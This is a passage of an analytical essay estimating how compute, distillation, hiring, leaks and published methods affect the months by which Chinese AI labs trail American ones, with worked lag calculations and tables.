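If compute matters so much, it is surprising that followers keep up at all. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch researcher Anson Ho asks what could make up for a tenfold gap, and points out that the answer has to help followers more than leaders, because a technique that helps both equally would leave the gap unchanged.

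Ho doubts that copying passes this test, since leaders read followers' papers and hire from poorer labs too. Economists have found large spillovers in other industries, but nothing on this scale. In one study he cites, a firm's market value rose 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Ho admits that market value isn't directly comparable with compute.

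A rough calculation shows how much current methods could help a follower. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that methods also improve threefold a year, slightly less than Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain implies, and that the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute.

If the follower's methods are as old as the leader's model that it is trying to match, it has to wait until it can afford as much compute as the leader used:

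lag = 12 × ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 17 months

If it always has the leader's newest methods, they make up for part of the missing compute:

lag = 12 × ln 10 / ln (5 × 3) ≈ 10 months

A follower that learns the leaders' methods at once therefore gains about seven months over one that learns them late. That figure covers every way of getting the methods, including papers and the follower's own discoveries, so hiring, talk and theft can account for only part of it. The gain could be larger than seven months, because a follower that was cut off completely might have even older methods. It is smaller if methods improve more slowly than threefold a year.

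Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, less than the ten months expected of a follower with complete know-how. To trail by only seven, such a follower would have needed some other advantage equivalent to about doubling its compute. Matching the four-month lag of open-weight models in early 2026 would take an advantage equivalent to quadrupling it.

Some of this may be an illusion. On private tests, *How far behind are open models?* put open models eight to ten months behind, which leaves little or nothing to explain. The gap between training runs may also be smaller than the gap between budgets, since a follower can spend a larger share of its money on the final run. But Epoch AI's speculative figures for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show a tenfold gap between the training runs too.

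### What saved experiments could buy

A lab that knows which experiments to skip can spend the money on a bigger final run. Denain and Wu's figures, which earlier gave an upper limit on the saving, can also show what it would buy. If *f* is the share of research compute spending that goes to final training runs, and know-how saves a fraction *s* of the rest, final runs grow by a factor of

(*f* + *s*(1 − *f*)) / *f*

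Final runs' share of the budget, *f*, is 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai (Zhipu AI). If know-how halved everything else in MiniMax's budget and the savings went to final runs, their share would grow 2.7 times, to 61.3%. The months in the table are how long frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, takes to grow by the same factor.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs' share of research compute spending | 22.6% | 12.3% |
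| Growth of final runs if other spending halved | 2.7 times | 4.6 times |
| The same in months | 7 | 11 |
| Growth if other spending fell to zero | 4.4 times | 8.1 times |
| The same in months | 11 | 16 |

The last two rows show an upper limit that no lab could reach, because a new employee can't make training data or unreleased models free. The starting shares are also uncertain. Video models account for a large part of MiniMax's final runs, and without them MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's.

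The estimates also depend on the rate used to convert compute gains into months. Leaders advance through better methods as well as more compute, so a given gain in compute saves a follower less time than the table suggests. At the combined rate of 15-fold a year, the range falls from 7–16 months to about 4–9.

Know-how would save followers more time if growth in training compute slowed. Longer training runs have provided about a third of that growth, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their useful limit of nine months around 2027. If training compute then grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate for the total power of AI chips sold each quarter, a 2.7-fold gain would be worth 13 months instead of seven. Leaders would also find it harder to pull ahead by buying chips.

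These figures describe what extra know-how could add. MiniMax and Z.ai already get some know-how from the leaders, and losing it would set them back less. Nobody knows how much it has reduced the experiments each company needs per dollar of final training. If it has halved them, losing it would double that number, and on the same budget their final runs would shrink by a factor of 1.8 or 1.9. That is a loss of four to five months at the fivefold rate, or about three months at the combined rate.

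The calculation covers only the search for methods and leaves out how better methods improve the final run. The rounding fix that Khatri and colleagues adopted raised the ceiling of their training method from 0.52 to 0.61. A lab without the fix could have spent its whole budget on one enormous run and still not reached 0.61, so saved compute is not an adequate measure of that kind of know-how.

### Distillation as a rival explanation

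Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. It might therefore account for the missing twofold or fourfold gain. Anson Ho's best guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, though he calls his evidence patchy.

Part of that evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models provide similar evidence. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. But GPT-5-mini does worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

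The American government goes much further. In a joint advisory on distillation published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hide who is asking. They wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development and made it much faster and cheaper, but gave no figures for the time or money saved.

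Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates, but not for the original R1, released in January 2025.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 followed in July. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says he thinks this left too little time for Fable 5 to have made any difference. The agencies may have seen account records that Lambert hasn't. But even if Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers, that doesn't show how much they improved K3.

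The amount of copied material is disputed less than its effect. According to Lawfare, Anthropic says that Chinese labs had 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. If each one averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, MiniMax's share would exceed 100 billion tokens, many times the number used to distil DeepSeek-R1.

Lambert argues that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may explain only part of a follower's progress, even when it involves a lot of text. Developers use these answers mainly at the start of post-training, to give their own model examples of good reasoning. A typical set has about a million prompts. Developers then spend a long time generating and filtering more examples, and follow that with a lot of reinforcement learning. Since reinforcement learning now provides more of the final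 performance than it used to, he thinks distillation matters less than before. The strongest model often isn't the best one to distill from either, so a follower may do just as well with a smaller or an open one.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, supports this. Zyphra distils other models because it's much cheaper and less trouble than paying people to write examples. The author thinks Chinese labs could get data of similar quality from experts in China if they had to.

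Officials and industry insiders disagree about how much of Chinese labs' progress distillation explains. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who knew how Chinese developers work called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a lab needs good engineering to benefit from the copied answers. Each side also has an interest in its version, since the US government wants tighter controls and people close to Chinese labs would prefer to credit the labs' own work.

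Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, has come closest to answering how Chinese labs would fare without distillation. After visiting most of the leading ones in 2026, he concluded that losing it would be a "temporary setback" for some of them. He thinks independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, because China has no equivalent of the American firms that sell expert-written training data, while ByteDance and Alibaba can draw on data from their other businesses. Xu expects Chinese suppliers to fill the gap once there is demand, although one lab told him it had already tried some and found the quality poor.

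Distillation and hiring can partly replace each other. A lab can learn how a rival's model is meant to behave from the model's answers or from someone who wrote its training examples. If American labs blocked distillation completely, followers would have more reason to hire people who know how to produce good data without it. But a lab can learn some things from a new hire that it can't learn from a model's answers, such as why a method failed.

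American developers distil too. China's commerce ministry says that many have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry was responding to an American accusation, but Thinking Machines openly used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Because distillation also helps American followers, it explains less of Chinese followers' lead over them than it might seem to.

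### The case that secrets outweigh compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that unpublished methods would soon matter more than a tenfold advantage in compute. He estimated that better methods had been making compute about three times as effective each year, a gain roughly equal to that from the growth in compute itself. He thought people underrated secrets because the labs had until recently published nearly everything. Now that they had stopped, he expected American labs to pull years ahead, with an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times the compute, unless their secrets leaked.

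He was sure they would leak, because thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with hardly any background checks or separation between teams, and a Chinese lab could offer any of those people $100 million. He predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

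No public case confirms Aschenbrenner's forecast. Ding copied Google's files before Aschenbrenner made it, and the files contained no training recipes. The closest case to the transfer he feared is Yao Shunyu's lawful move from OpenAI to Tencent in late 2025, and outsiders can't tell what Yao's new colleagues learned. A successful spy would leave no public trace, though, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence against the forecast.

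The spread of the period's most important breakthrough is better evidence. Aschenbrenner correctly expected the breakthrough to come from reinforcement learning and data generated by models. But Chinese labs seem to have started copying OpenAI's reasoning models only after o1 came out, and DeepSeek published a working recipe in January 2025. Chinese labs had the breakthrough before the 12 months were up, and there is no sign that they needed to steal it.

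Distillation, published methods and independent discovery would explain why American labs are only months ahead, and there is direct evidence for all three. Someone who shares his view could argue instead that secrets must have leaked, because if they were worth as much as he thought, American labs would now be years ahead. That argument is valid, but it assumes the value of the secrets, which is the point in dispute.

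The growth rate he uses suggests a smaller advantage than he expected. If methods improve threefold a year, a seven-month lead in methods is worth about twice the compute. A lab would need a two-year lead for a tenfold advantage and a four-year lead for a hundredfold one, and outsiders would have to discover nothing for themselves in that time. He also expected breakthroughs beyond this steady progress. Reasoning was one, but it stayed exclusive to OpenAI for only about ten weeks after the release.

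He was more convincing when he argued that labs can keep secrets. Trading firms protect strategies that an employee could explain in an hour, and perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of any one method. American labs have since adopted some of the measures he wanted, so the forecast may also have failed partly because people took his warning seriously.

The argument could still prove correct later. Leaders can run more copies of the best models on their own research, and Epoch AI expects this speedup to become important within a few years. If it lets a lab make two years of progress in methods before anyone else can copy them, those secret methods could help the lab as much as ten times the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which would widen the gap even without better secrets.

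### A range for each channel

The ranges below are estimates based on judgement for a Chinese follower such as Moonshot or Z.ai, with about a tenth of a leader's compute. Each row shows how many months closing one channel for good would eventually add to the follower's lag if the others stayed open.

| What closes | Extra months behind | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring from leaders, including returnees | 0 to 3 | Low | Few recent staff of leading labs are known to have moved to China |
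| Talk and accidental leaks | 0 to 1 | Low to moderate | Ten months of rumours about o1 produced no visible imitation |
| Theft | 0 to 4 | Very low | Known thefts achieved little, but unknown ones may have done more |
| Hiring, talk and theft together | 1 to 6 | Low | Each can replace part of what the others carry |
| Distillation | 1 to 6 at first, then fewer | Low to moderate | It may be worth several times the compute, but other data can replace some of it |
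| Papers and open weights | 6 or more | Moderate that it exceeds hiring, low for the number | Most followers build on published methods, including one another's |
| Nine-tenths of the follower's remaining compute | 10 to 17 | Moderate | The growth rates of compute and methods |

The upper end for hiring, talk and theft together is a little below the seven months that immediate access to all the leaders' methods would be worth. The lower end is above zero because it would be strange if years of conversations and job changes had passed on nothing useful. Buck and Anders's 2.5 months of foresight is within the range, but they were valuing information for safety work, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

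A follower that is seven months behind in December 2026 has reached the leaders' level of May 2026, 38 months after GPT-4 came out. The one to six months gained through the three channels are about 3% to 16% of those 38 months of progress. If all three had been closed permanently, the same follower would now be eight to 13 months behind.

A richer follower with older methods could depend much more on hiring. For a company in Meta's position in 2025, the gain from hiring might range from three months to more than a year. Meta could apply a recruit's advice on a very large cluster the same week.

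The estimate for theft is the least reliable, because a single long-serving informant inside a leading lab could help a follower more than all the returnees of the same period, and the public evidence would look the same as it does now.
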